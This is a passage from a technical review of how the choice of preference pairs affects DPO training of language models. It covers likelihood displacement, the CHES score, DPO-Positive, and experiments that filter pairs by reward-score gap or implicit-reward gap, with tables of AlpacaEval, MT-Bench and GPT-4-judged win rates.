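Here $r_w$ is the chosen response's implicit reward, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty is zero while the chosen response is at least as likely as under the reference policy. Below that level, the chosen response's gradient is multiplied by $1+\lambda$, so its likelihood keeps falling only if $a \cdot b$ exceeds $(1+\lambda)\|a\|^2$. When Yuan and colleagues trained Mistral 7B to summarize Reddit posts, ordinary DPO lowered the likelihood of both responses, while DPO-Positive raised the likelihood of the chosen one. The developers of Bielik, a Polish language model, used DPO-Positive on over 72,000 examples, according to the *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025).

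DPO-Positive does not guarantee that the model learns the right ranking. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a small simulation with three responses, in which one pair supplied 50 of the 60 comparisons. DPO gave the best response a probability of 0.21 and DPO-Positive gave it 0.30, but both ranked it last.

### Similarity inside the model

Razin and colleagues found displacement even with one-word responses. They trained each of three models on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and variants of "Yes" became more likely. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but it went to other spellings of "yes", which is harmless.

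Yuan and colleagues prove that DPO should make one-word chosen responses more likely, but they assume that only the model's last layer changes and that all plausible words start equally likely. Razin and colleagues also let the model's internal representation of the prompt change. Each word has a vector, and the word's score is the inner product of that vector with the representation. DPO moves the representation in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's vector.

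Suppose the vectors are $(-1, 1)$ for "No", $(-1.5, -1)$ for "Never" and $(1, 1)$ for "Yes". The vector for "No" minus the vector for "Never" is $(0.5, 2)$. A step in that direction raises the score of "No" by 1.5 and the score of "Yes" by 2.5, because subtracting "Never" removes most of what the two negative words have in common.

For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. Let $H_w$ be the sum of the model's internal representations over all positions in the chosen response, and $H_l$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

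$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \|H_w\|^2$$

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition, with representations in place of gradients. A higher score predicts more displacement.

To test CHES, Razin and colleagues sorted UltraFeedback pairs by score and took 512 pairs from each of five points between the lowest and the highest. They trained a separate DPO model on each subset. The higher the CHES score, the more the likelihood of the chosen responses fell, for all three models. Edit distance did not predict displacement. For nearly every subset sorted by edit distance, the chosen responses became more likely on average, and the few decreases were minor. Edit distance therefore may not be a reliable general warning sign, although it may still matter in datasets with many near-copies.

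The raw CHES score also reflects length. Representations of different responses nearly always have a positive inner product, so a long rejected response raises the score even if its content is quite different. Pairs with high scores often had longer rejected responses, so the test doesn't show how much of the effect came from similarity and how much from length.

Razin and colleagues used a length-corrected version in an experiment whose only goal was to make models refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. Refusals were preferred to non-refusals, and a reward model picked the winner when both responses were the same type. Both were refusals for more than 70% of requests. DPO training instead lowered the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5%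 to 54.8%.

Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to have higher CHES scores, and training on either kind alone lowered refusal rates. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores prevented the drop. It also raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised fine-tuning term, which rewards the chosen response directly. Keeping more than about 15% of the pairs brought the problem back.

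### Later evidence and other explanations

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the role of gradient overlap, but it also suggests that overlap occurs between responses that are not near-copies. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (Saini, Tang and colleagues, 2026) examines tokens, the words and word pieces that a model processes, in Anthropic's dialogue data. It reports that 69 token types, such as common words and punctuation marks, made up 55.1% of all response tokens and 85.9% of the tokens shared by the two responses in a pair.

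These tokens indicate little about quality. When Saini and colleagues kept only the frequent tokens, a reward model matched the human label 51.7% of the time, close to chance. When they removed those tokens, it matched 61.4% of the time. Leaving frequent tokens out of the DPO score reduced the overlap between chosen and rejected gradients at every checkpoint measured. It also raised the length-controlled win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 from 49.7% to 52.8%. Saini and colleagues treat the reduced overlap as a possible but unproven reason for the improvement.

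*Stable Preference Optimization* also derives that the chosen response's probability falls when the two responses are similar. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), one training step on a single pair made the chosen response and lightly edited versions of it more likely, with almost no effect on unrelated responses. Lowering the probability of a rejected response should likewise lower that of its near-copies, which may include the chosen response.

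Other explanations for displacement, the fall in the chosen response's probability, don't require the two responses to be similar. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that, in theory, lowering the rejected response's probability is enough to minimize the DPO loss. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) suggests that displacement can be a normal part of learning a preference with many criteria. Learning such a preference spreads probability over a wider range of responses, so the reference policy's most likely responses, which often include the chosen ones, lose some.

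Newer training methods still try to prevent it. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the rejected response's gradient once that response is unlikely, and reports that chosen responses then gain probability. *GAW-PO* (2026) protects tokens in the rejected response whose gradients align with those of chosen responses.

### Score gap and text distance

The two replies to "How have you been?" have the same score but share few words, so their gradients may overlap relatively little. Two solutions to a multiplication problem should get very different scores if one ends in 144 and the other in 145, even if the rest of their text is identical.

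Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, combine the two properties in a distance-calibrated reward margin:

$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(r_\Delta) - 0.5}{e_\Delta + p_\Delta + 1}$$

Here $r_\Delta$ is the score gap from a reward model, $e_\Delta$ is the edit distance in tokens, and $p_\Delta$ is the absolute difference between the two log probabilities under the reference policy. DCRM is meant to favor pairs that differ in quality and in little else. A tie in score has a DCRM of zero at any distance. A pair with a score gap of 0.1 has the same DCRM as a pair with a gap of 1 if its denominator is about nine times smaller.

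Huang and Goyal trained three small chat models on different sets of pairs for UltraFeedback prompts and measured the change in AlpacaEval win rate. Across the training sets, the correlation with improvement was 0.59 for average DCRM, 0.43 for the score gap alone and −0.51 for edit distance. Sets with more similar responses therefore tended to produce larger improvements, which is evidence against similar wording being generally harmful. But the most similar pairs usually came from a single model, often the one being trained, and that may have helped for other reasons.

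A more controlled test used the same five responses per prompt from LLaMA-2-7B-Chat and changed only how the pair was selected.

| Pair selected for each prompt | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|
| No DPO training | 12.57% |
| Widest score gap | 22.36% |
| Highest DCRM | 22.41% |
| Highest DCRM, ignoring edit distance | 24.04% |
| Smallest distance, ignoring score gap | 14.81% |

Most of the benefit came from the score gap. Text distance mattered more when the two responses came from different models. For those pairs, selecting by DCRM instead of score gap alone raised the win rate by 0.6 points for LLaMA-2, 2.8 for LLaMA-3.2 and 1.7 for Gemma. But the selected responses were hundreds of token edits apart on average, so these results are weak evidence about pairs that differ in one word.

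Huang and Goyal also show that irrelevant differences can mislead training. They always marked a response from Gemma-2-9B as chosen and one from the weaker Mistral-7B as rejected. LLaMA-2 learned to use more emojis, and its raw win rate fell from 10.43% to 8.99%. When a reward model labeled the same responses instead, the win rate rose to 11.51%.

### Whether small score gaps cause displacement

Pang and colleagues attribute the harm from small-gap pairs to likelihood displacement, but their evidence for this is weak. When they compare training on small and large gaps, they plot the loss, the accuracy of the implicit rewards and the implicit gaps. None of these shows whether the chosen responses became less likely. Their embedding measurements also did not show that the two responses in a small-gap pair are more alike.

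Pang and colleagues' tests of existing remedies fit the displacement explanation poorly. On UltraFeedback, DPO gave Llama-3-8B a length-controlled win rate of 9.37%. DPO-Positive reached only 4.53%, and CHES filtering reached 8.13% when it kept 90% of the pairs and 6.16% when it kept half. If displacement were the main problem, at least one of these remedies should have helped. But poor tuning could explain the DPO-Positive result, and losing data could explain the filtering results, since they report no comparison with random removal. Razin and colleagues also suggest that displacement may often be harmless in general instruction-following.

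The refusal experiment is the best evidence for a link. Two refusals are tied on the only quality training was meant to teach, and their internal representations also tend to be similar. Choosing the winner of such ties at random gave similar results to using the reward model. But in this dataset, tied responses do the same thing, so responses with similar scores have similar content by design. In UltraFeedback, a rating combines several qualities, so responses with similar scores can differ in content.

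A direct test would compare small-gap pairs with large-gap pairs of similar CHES score and length, and track the probability of the chosen responses. Until such a test links score gaps to displacement, a score-gap threshold is a poor tool for preventing it. The threshold would keep the pair of solutions ending in 144 and 145 but discard tied responses that have little text in common.

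## Experiments that remove or isolate small-gap pairs

Researchers can measure the effect of small score gaps directly by training the same model on pairs with different gaps. Some experiments compare subsets of small-gap and large-gap pairs. Others drop every pair whose gap is below a threshold and compare this with training on all the data. Most evaluate the trained models on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 prompts on which a language model judges whether the trained model's answer beats a baseline model's. AlpacaEval 2 also gives a length-controlled win rate, which corrects for answer length.

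### Varying the gap within each prompt

Xiao and colleagues ran the best-controlled experiment. They sampled 200 responses to each UltraFeedback prompt from each of four models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored them with the reward model ArmoRM. For each prompt they picked seven responses: the highest-scoring, the lowest-scoring, and the five closest to the mean score and to one and two standard deviations above and below it. Seven responses make 21 pairs, so they built 21 datasets per model and trained a separate DPO model on each. Every dataset had one pair per prompt, so the number of pairs and the mix of prompts were the same across datasets.

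Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 23.75% before DPO. Training on pairs in which the chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected response scored one standard deviation above it raised the win rate to 34.63%. When the rejected response instead scored two standard deviations below the mean, the win rate rose to 48.18%. The narrow pairs gave a little under half the improvement of the wide ones.

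A stricter repeat with 400 samples per prompt always uses the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and changes only the rejected response. The gaps in the table are estimates that assume normally distributed scores.

| Rejected response | Gap in standard deviations | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | about 6 | 42.01% | 42.04% |
| Two below the mean | about 5 | 49.09% | 50.23% |
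| One below the mean | about 4 | 48.27% | 49.76% |
| At the mean | about 3 | 48.21% | 48.76% |
| One above the mean | about 2 | 42.32% | 38.35% |
| Two above the mean | about 1 | 28.42% | 27.81% |

The size of the score gap hardly matters between three and five standard deviations. At two standard deviations, the model still gets about 73% of the best improvement, but at one it gets only 18%.

Wrong labels probably explain only part of this drop. In the earlier example with $s = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, a label has a 16% chance of being flipped when the scores are one standard deviation apart and a 2% chance when they are two apart. If ArmoRM's real error rate is similar, most labels in the last row are correct. The two responses also differ less in quality, so the model learns less even from a correct label.

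Pairs with the widest score gap did worse than pairs with moderate gaps. Training on the best and worst of $n$ samples gave win rates of 45.23%, 46.88%, 42.98% and 42.01% for $n$ = 5, 20, 60 and 400. Xiao and colleagues attribute the decline to overfitting, and argue that the term $\log \sigma(r_w - r_l)$ saturates when the rewards $r_w$ and $r_l$ are far apart. But they use the reward model's scores in this term, while the DPO loss uses the implicit reward gap, which starts at zero. A simpler possibility is that the worst of 400 responses is often broken in some way, and a model that rarely writes such responses gains little from learning to avoid them.

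The pair's position in the score distribution also seems to matter. With a gap of about one standard deviation, choosing a response two standard deviations above the mean and rejecting one that was one above gave 35.15%. Choosing the highest-scoring response and rejecting one that was two above gave 28.42%. With a gap of about two standard deviations, the corresponding figures were 46.79% and 42.32%. Perhaps the very highest scores are scoring errors more often than would be expected under a normal distribution.

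These differences look too large to be noise. In a further test with 200 samples, Xiao and colleagues looked for rejected responses three and four standard deviations below the mean. The lowest of 200 normal draws averages only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, so both searches should usually return the lowest-scoring response again. The three nearly identical datasets gave 43.11%, 43.61% and 44.10%, which suggests that repeated runs vary by about one percentage point.

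Two other experiments found an effect in the same direction but had weaker controls. Pang and colleagues divided UltraFeedback into three groups by rating gap, drew 5,000 pairs from each, and trained Llama-3-8B on them with DPO. Both the raw and the length-controlled win rates rose from the group with the smallest gaps to the group with the largest. However, the three groups contain different prompts, and their chosen responses may differ in quality. If Pang and colleagues used their usual setting of one pass with 128 pairs per update, 5,000 pairs gave only 39 updates, so the results may reflect how fast a model learns from each group more than how good it eventually becomes.

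*Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization* generated four images per prompt and scored them with ImageReward, a reward model for images. Training on the pair with the largest gap for each prompt gave the fastest progress and the best final model. Training on the pair with the smallest gap gave slow progress, and training on all six possible pairs gave a result in between, despite using six times as much data. This comparison does not isolate the effect of gap size, because the pairs can also differ in the quality of the preferred image. In the paper's own example, where the four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, the largest-gap pair teaches the model to prefer the one good image, while the smallest-gap pair teaches it to prefer the second-worst image to the worst.

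### Near ties and contradicted labels

In these experiments, the same scores determine both the chosen response and the gap, so the gap is never negative. Deng and colleagues instead used three datasets that already had labels: TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts), Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogues (HH), and UltraFeedback. They measured the gaps with a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, so a negative gap means that the response labelled as rejected scored higher than the chosen one.

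After removing outliers, they took 2,000 pairs from the top of the range, 2,000 from the bottom, and 2,000 at random from those with gaps between −1 and 1. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on each subset for two passes. For TL;DR and HH, GPT-4 judged the model's answers against the dataset's chosen responses on 400 test prompts. For UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged them against answers from Text-Davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, using the original AlpacaEval. The first version of the paper includes the win rates before training, but the latest version leaves them out. The other win rates below are the same in both versions.

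| Training data | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.00% | 70.25% | 61.49% |
| 2,000 pairs, largest gaps | 66.25% | 82.25% | 91.18% |
| 2,000 pairs, gaps near zero | 42.00% | 76.50% | 73.29% |
| 2,000 pairs, most negative gaps | 22.00% | 69.75% | 25.84% |
| 2,000 random pairs | 46.50% | 84.25% | 82.86% |
| All pairs | 36.75% | 92.00% | 80.99% |

Training on near ties improved the model by 6 to 12 points on all three datasets, less than training on random pairs did. Pairs with strongly negative gaps lowered the win rate by 12 points on TL;DR and 36 on UltraFeedback. Updates from near ties partly cancel out, but if the reward model is usually right about the strongly negative pairs, most of their labels are flipped and their updates consistently push the trained model towards worse responses.

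On HH, the pairs with the largest gaps were no better than random ones, and the pairs with negative gaps did no measurable harm. The reward model's scores seem to have been only weakly related to the judge's ratings there. Deng and colleagues suggest that these dialogues were unlike the reward model's training data. Training on all 86,372 pairs gave better results than training on any subset chosen by score gap, though a subset chosen by implicit gap did about as well as the full set, at 92.25%.

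These pairs are near ties only by Skywork's scores, which may explain why they helped at all. People labeled the pairs in TL;DR and HH, and GPT-4 labeled those in UltraFeedback. The labels may reflect a clear difference that Skywork missed, so they can be right well over half the time.

Pang and colleagues studied UltraFeedback pairs in which the labeller gave both responses the same rating. They took 2,000 pairs of good responses and 2,000 pairs of bad ones, and trained two models on each set.

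| Model | Before DPO | Tied pairs, both good | Tied pairs, both bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, length-controlled | 3.73% | 2.68% | 2.88% |
| Llama-3-8B, raw | 10.19% | 6.34% | 7.58% |
| Mistral-7B, length-controlled | 2.39% | 4.20% | 3.27% |
| Mistral-7B, raw | 1.24% | 2.42% | 1.93% |

Llama's raw win rate on the good pairs fell by almost four points, which is probably a real drop because each figure has a standard error of about one point. Mistral's rose slightly, by about ten wins in 805 comparisons. Llama's decline is more striking because one pass over 2,000 pairs, at 128 pairs per update, is only 16 updates. In their main experiments, Pang and colleagues used a learning rate five times higher for Llama than for Mistral. If they did so here too, Llama would have been more likely to learn arbitrary labels.

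Xiao and colleagues found that all their models stayed above their starting points, and concluded that DPO is robust to the choice of pairs. But their experiment did not include real ties, since the closest responses in their grid are still roughly three quarters of a standard deviation apart. It also did not include contradicted labels, because the reward model always scores the chosen response higher.

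A filter that keeps only pairs with large positive gaps removes both near ties and contradicted labels, and removing the contradicted labels may account for most of its benefit. Deng and colleagues did not train on a dataset with only one of these groups removed, so their results don't show how much each removal helps. The results do show that a filter should take the sign of the gap into account. A filter that ranks pairs by the absolute gap between a second scorer's ratings would keep the most harmful pairs, which have large negative gaps.

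### Loss curves

The training loss falls quickly on large-gap pairs and slowly on small-gap ones. Pang and colleagues found this in their three UltraFeedback groups, where the large-gap group also reached wider gaps in implicit reward and had a higher share of pairs whose implicit reward ranking matched the labels. In Xiao and colleagues' experiment, the loss hardly moved when the highest-scoring response was paired with the response scoring two standard deviations above the mean. They call this underfitting, but the same result would be expected if the labels contain little that a model can learn.

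But a rapidly falling loss does not mean that the data is good. Xiao and colleagues plotted the loss for six datasets. It fell lowest on the pairs of highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses, yet models trained on those pairs were worse than models trained on less extreme ones. Deng and colleagues found that the loss fell about as fast on pairs with strongly negative gaps as on pairs with large positive gaps, while the loss on near-zero pairs levelled off at a higher value. The negative pairs follow a consistent but wrong pattern, which the model learns easily. A loss curve can therefore help a developer recognize nearly random labels, but not consistently reversed ones.

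### Filtering compared with using all the data

Deng and colleagues tested whether training on a smaller set of clear pairs beats training on the whole dataset. They selected 6,000 pairs, about a tenth of the data, and evaluated the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2. They used two versions of Llama-3-8B, a base model with basic instruction training and Meta's Instruct model. The datasets were UltraFeedback and Llama-UltraFeedback, which uses the same prompts but pairs the best and worst of five responses from the Instruct model, as in the SimPO recipe. The table gives length-controlled win rates.

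| Model and dataset | Before DPO | 6,000 random pairs | 6,000 pairs with the largest gaps | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, UltraFeedback | 9.61% | 12.33% | 16.61% | 17.32% |
| Instruct, UltraFeedback | 22.92% | 22.74% | 26.28% | 28.64% |
| Base, Llama-UltraFeedback | 9.61% | 11.58% | 21.11% | 19.92% |
| Instruct, Llama-UltraFeedback | 22.92% | 31.51% | 35.10% | 32.31% |

Training on the pairs with the largest gaps beat training on an equal number of random pairs in all four cases, by 3.5 to 9.5 points, but beat training on the full dataset in only two. Selecting by score gap saves a lot of training, but it does not reliably produce a better model than using all the pairs. Deng and colleagues' method, which also requires a large implicit gap, beat the full dataset in all four cases, by 1.4 to 4.1 points.

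Filtering helped on Llama-UltraFeedback even though each pair was the best and worst of five responses, which should already produce wide gaps. The pairs were selected using PairRM scores, while the filter used Skywork, so it could remove pairs on which the two reward models disagreed.

Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, varied the minimum rating gap a pair needed to be used in training. They studied Direct Nash Optimization, which in practice amounts to repeated rounds of DPO on fresh data. In each round, the model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o rates these and its own answer from 0 to 6. They tried minimum gaps of one to five points with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and had GPT-4o judge the trained models' answers against its own.

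| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average rating of rejected responses | Length-controlled win rate | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.60% | 2,978 characters |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.72% | 2,931 |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 38.99% | 2,619 |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.38% | 2,551 |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.13% | 2,542 |

The model's win rate was 31.71% before training, and training raised it by a similar amount at every threshold. The win rates after training span 2.4 points, with one run per threshold and a standard error of up to 1.9 points on each raw win rate. Raising the minimum gap from one to five kept only about one pair in eighty, apparently without lowering the win rate. The remaining 1,815 pairs make only about 57 updates at 32 pairs per update.

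The sweep does not show whether near ties are harmful, because even the lowest threshold excludes exact ties. Ratings are whole numbers, so a minimum gap of one keeps every pair in which GPT-4o rated the two answers differently, provided the better answer qualifies as a chosen response. Tsai and colleagues had no run without a filter, but they note that Rosset and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2024, compared large-gap filtering with training on all pairs and found that filtering helped. The two results are compatible if most of the benefit comes from removing ties and pairs with the smallest gaps.

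Other details of the pipeline mattered more than the threshold. Tsai and colleagues did two other runs with a minimum gap of two but different training scripts and settings. These reached 43.90% and 45.32%, compared with 37.72% in the sweep. Differences this large could easily hide a small benefit from filtering.

### What else changes with the gap

A smaller dataset means fewer updates, which alone can help or hurt. On TL;DR, training on Deng and colleagues' 2,000 random pairs gave a win rate almost 10 points higher than training on all 92,858 pairs. On HH, the full dataset gave a win rate almost 8 points higher than the random subset. A filtered subset may therefore beat the full dataset only because training was shorter, so a fair test compares it with a random subset of the same size.

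Training on clear pairs moves the model further from the reference policy than training on the same number of near ties, because updates from clear pairs reinforce one another. Chen and colleagues controlled for this by comparing models at equal distances from the reference, but the subset experiments above did not. Training on near ties with a higher learning rate or for more passes might make up some of the difference. Tsai and colleagues found that the choice between two learning rates shifted some win rates by 5 to 10 points.

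Overly aggressive training settings can also make large-gap pairs harmful, even though their labels are clear. When Deng and colleagues lowered $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 and trained two Instruct models on 6,000 large-gap pairs, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and their win rates dropped by more than 10 points. In the Mistral model, the log probability of the chosen responses fell from about −400 to −1,400 and that of the rejected ones from −600 to −4,600, an extreme case of likelihood displacement. Lowering the learning rate or stopping after one pass through the data prevented the breakdown.

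Large-gap pairs also tend to have better chosen responses, but the evidence suggests that imitating better text is only a minor factor in the improvement. Xiao and colleagues used the same chosen responses throughout, and their results still varied by more than 20 points. In Tsai and colleagues' sweep, the average rating of the chosen responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0 at every threshold. Pang and colleagues' tied pairs had little effect on the length-controlled win rate whether both responses were good or both were bad.

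Filtering can also remove whole prompts. UltraFeedback Binarized has one pair per prompt, so if the pair is dropped, the model never trains on that prompt. With a minimum gap of five, Tsai and colleagues kept at most 1,815 of about 64,000 prompts, or less than 3%. Filtering removes some kinds of prompts more often than others. Deng and colleagues note that sampling tends to produce ambiguous pairs when a prompt has one obvious answer or is too hard for the model. If every response to a hard mathematics question is wrong, a gap filter may remove the question, even though the model might have learned from it with a better answer. Sampling more responses would sometimes produce a clear pair, so the prompt could be kept.

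Length is harder to rule out. If a scorer gives long answers higher scores, large-gap pairs will more often have a long chosen response. In Xiao and colleagues' table, widening the gap from two to five standard deviations raised the raw win rate by 11.9 points and the length-controlled win rate by 6.8, so length probably accounts for part of the raw improvement. Tsai and colleagues instead found shorter answers at higher thresholds. They suggest this is because GPT-4o's answers, which are typically shorter than the model's, made up a larger share of the chosen responses at those thresholds.

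Finally, the judge may share the rater's preferences. In Tsai and colleagues' study, GPT-4o wrote some of the responses, rated all of them, and judged the final models. Pairs with a large gap in its ratings most clearly reflect GPT-4o's preferences, and GPT-4o then gives the model higher scores for having learned those preferences. When Tsai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B Instruct as the rater instead, the improvement over the starting model fell from 13.6 to 8.4 points. Either GPT-4o rated the responses more accurately, or part of the larger improvement came from using the same model as rater and judge.

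This overlap is smaller in Xiao and colleagues' experiment, where a separate reward model supplied the scores. It may also help explain the results on HH, where the scorer and the judge seem to have disagreed and pairs with large gaps did no better than random pairs. None of these experiments had people judge the trained models.

### Choosing a threshold

If errors are normal, a developer can calculate the threshold from the highest flip probability they are willing to accept. Solving the earlier formula for the observed gap gives

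$$d_{\min} = z\,\frac{\sqrt{2s^2(\tau^2 + 2s^2)}}{\tau}$$

where $s$ and $\tau$ are as before and $z$ is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the accepted probability. For a limit of 10%, $z$ is 1.28. A pair exactly at the threshold then has a 10% chance of a flipped label, and pairs with wider gaps have a smaller one.

| Scorer's error $s$ | Spread of true gaps $\tau$ | Threshold for 10% | Pairs kept |
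|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.96 | 65% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 5.4 | 0.03% |
| 2 | 4 | 4.4 | 36% |

A scorer with half the error needs less than half the threshold. The third row uses the same scorer as the first on a dataset whose responses are mostly of similar quality, and almost no pairs pass the threshold. That dataset needs a better scorer or more varied responses, since no threshold will leave a useful amount of reliable data. The last row doubles every score in the first, which changes the threshold but not which pairs are kept.

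A threshold from another paper is of little use unless the scorer and the responses are also the same. Coarse ratings further limit the choice of threshold. On Tsai and colleagues' scale from 0 to 6, raising the minimum gap from one to two removed 63% of the remaining pairs.

Keeping a fixed share of the data, such as the tenth with the largest gaps, avoids the problem of scale but not the problem of reliability, because the top tenth of a noisy dataset can contain more flipped labels than the middle of a clean one. Measuring gaps in standard deviations of each prompt's scores, as Xiao and colleagues did, yields a "wide" pair for every prompt, even if all its responses are equally good and the scores differ only by error.

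Thresholds don't transfer well between models either. In *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025) filtered UltraFeedback without using its scores. They calculated each response's average log probability per token under the reference policy, and kept pairs whose averages differed by at least a threshold, in either direction. Pairs with a larger difference also tended to have a larger gap in GPT-4's ratings. They trained three models and tested them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 scores answers out of 10.

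| Model | Before DPO | All pairs | Best filtered result | Share of pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 6.33 | 6.96 | 7.13 | 70% |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.55 | 7.40 | 7.80 | 31% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.56 | 7.74 | 7.88 | 57% |

For Mistral, keeping only 21% of the pairs gave 6.99, barely better than using all of them. Llama-3-8B did almost as well with 57% of the pairs (7.77) as with 31%, so the best threshold for a given model is uncertain too. Diwan and colleagues did not compare against random subsets of the same size, so some of the improvement could come from shorter training.

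A developer rarely knows $s$ or $\tau$, but can estimate the flip probability by having people relabel a few hundred pairs and checking how often they agree with the original labels at each gap. Using the same LLM judge again would overestimate how reliable the labels are. Human labels also contain errors, so agreement will stay below 100% even on clear pairs. A reasonable threshold is the gap beyond which agreement stops rising much. Comparing training on the filtered pairs with training on a random subset of the same size can then show whether the filter itself helps.

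## Why some studies find small-gap pairs the most useful

Several researchers recommend training only on close pairs. They usually mean pairs with a small implicit gap, where a model trained with DPO gives the two responses nearly equal implicit rewards. They argue that a model gains little from pairs it already ranks correctly and confidently, so a limited training budget should go to the others.

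### Keeping the smallest implicit gaps

In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin argue that small-gap pairs are the most useful. They compute an implicit reward gap for every pair in a dataset, using a Llama-3 model that has already had DPO training and its checkpoint from before that training. They then train a different model on the 10% of pairs with the lowest gaps.

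One of their reasons concerns the gradient. Among pairs with an implicit gap $m$ of zero or more, the factor $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ is largest at zero. They also argue from information. If the model gives the chosen response a probability $p = \sigma(m)$ of being preferred, its uncertainty is the entropy

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is highest at $p = 0.5$, where the implicit gap is zero.

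In their main DPO test, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on four datasets. SHP contains human preferences, and the other three have automatically generated labels. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where the model scored 2.57% before DPO.

| Dataset | Pairs | Smallest-gap 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 385,000 | 17.92% | 16.58% | 17.84% |
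| Skywork preferences | 77,000 | 20.56% | 19.60% | 18.13% |
| UltraFeedback | 61,000 | 18.41% | 17.53% | 18.44% |
| RLHFlow | 100,000 | 19.85% | 18.57% | 18.74% |

The smallest-gap tenth beat a random tenth on every dataset, by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A raw win rate near 18% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the consistency across datasets is more convincing than any single difference. On the Skywork data, the random tenth also beat the full dataset, so some of the smallest-gap tenth's advantage over full-data training probably comes from training on less data.

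Qi, Xu and Jin report that their method beats full-data training in over 67.5% of cases, but the share in their printed results is 64%. The small subset wins 7 of the 8 DPO comparisons but only 11 of the 20 for reward models. Reward models trained on the full data had the better overall score on three of the four datasets.

Length explains part of the benefit, but most of it has another source. The selected Skywork pairs have longer responses than average, and a reward model trained on the longest tenth of pairs scored 73.0%, compared with 71.9% for a random tenth and 75.9% for the smallest-gap tenth.

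### When an uncertain pair is informative

The entropy $H(p)$ measures how unsure the model is about the label. How much the label can teach also depends on how often labels are wrong. Suppose a model gives one response a probability $p$ of being truly better, its confidence is justified, and the label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$. The label then provides, on average,

$$I = H\big(p(1-\varepsilon) + (1-p)\,\varepsilon\big) - H(\varepsilon)$$

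bits of information about which response is better. One bit is enough to settle a question with two equally likely answers. The subtracted term is the part of the label's unpredictability that comes from labelling errors.

| Flip probability | Model undecided | Model 90% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.71 bits | 0.30 bits |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| 35% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 45% | 0.007 | 0.003 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |

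A label provides the most information when the model gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred, for any fixed flip probability below 50%, so Qi, Xu and Jin are right if all labels are equally reliable. But reliability matters far more than the model's uncertainty. A label with a 5% flip probability, on a pair where the model already gives one response a 90% chance, provides about forty times as much information as a label with a 45% flip probability on a pair where the model gives each response a 50% chance.

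The implicit gap can be small because the selector hasn't learned why one answer is better, in which case a correct label would help. It can also be small because the selector has learned that people like both answers equally, since the ideal implicit gap for a tie is zero. Entropy is near its maximum in both cases, so neither measure separates them.

Another problem with the gradient argument is that the gaps come from the selector model, not the model that Qi, Xu and Jin train. The trained model starts with the same gradient factor for every pair, and the selected pairs have larger gradients later only if this model also gives them small gaps. When Qi, Xu and Jin replaced the Llama selector with models from the Gemma and Tulu families, the resulting reward models scored within about one point of the original, which is some evidence that small gaps carry over between models. But near ties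 also keep a large gradient factor late in training, when their updates are mostly noise.

### Negative gaps

The derivation assumes that implicit gaps are never negative, but the method ranks pairs by signed gap. The ranking therefore starts with the pairs where the selector scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. If the selector disagrees with more than 10% of a dataset's labels, every pair in the lowest tenth has a negative gap, so the method selects these disagreements instead of pairs with nearly equal scores.

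This may be common. The 2026 LLM judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested disagreed with 20% to 28% of the labels in public DPO datasets, and an older Llama-3 selector is unlikely to agree with such labels much more often. It could be less common on cleaner data. A pair can still be useful for training when the selector disagrees with its label, if the label is right.

Deng and colleagues tested negative implicit gaps separately. They used the same three datasets and 3-billion-parameter Llama model as in their score-gap experiment, but selected 2,000 pairs by implicit gap. The table shows the win rates.

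| Training data | TL;DR | HH | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 34.00% | 70.25% | 61.49% |
| Largest implicit gaps | 30.75% | 92.25% | 89.81% |
| Implicit gaps near zero | 43.00% | 81.25% | 77.14% |
| Most negative implicit gaps | 19.75% | 32.00% | 37.02% |
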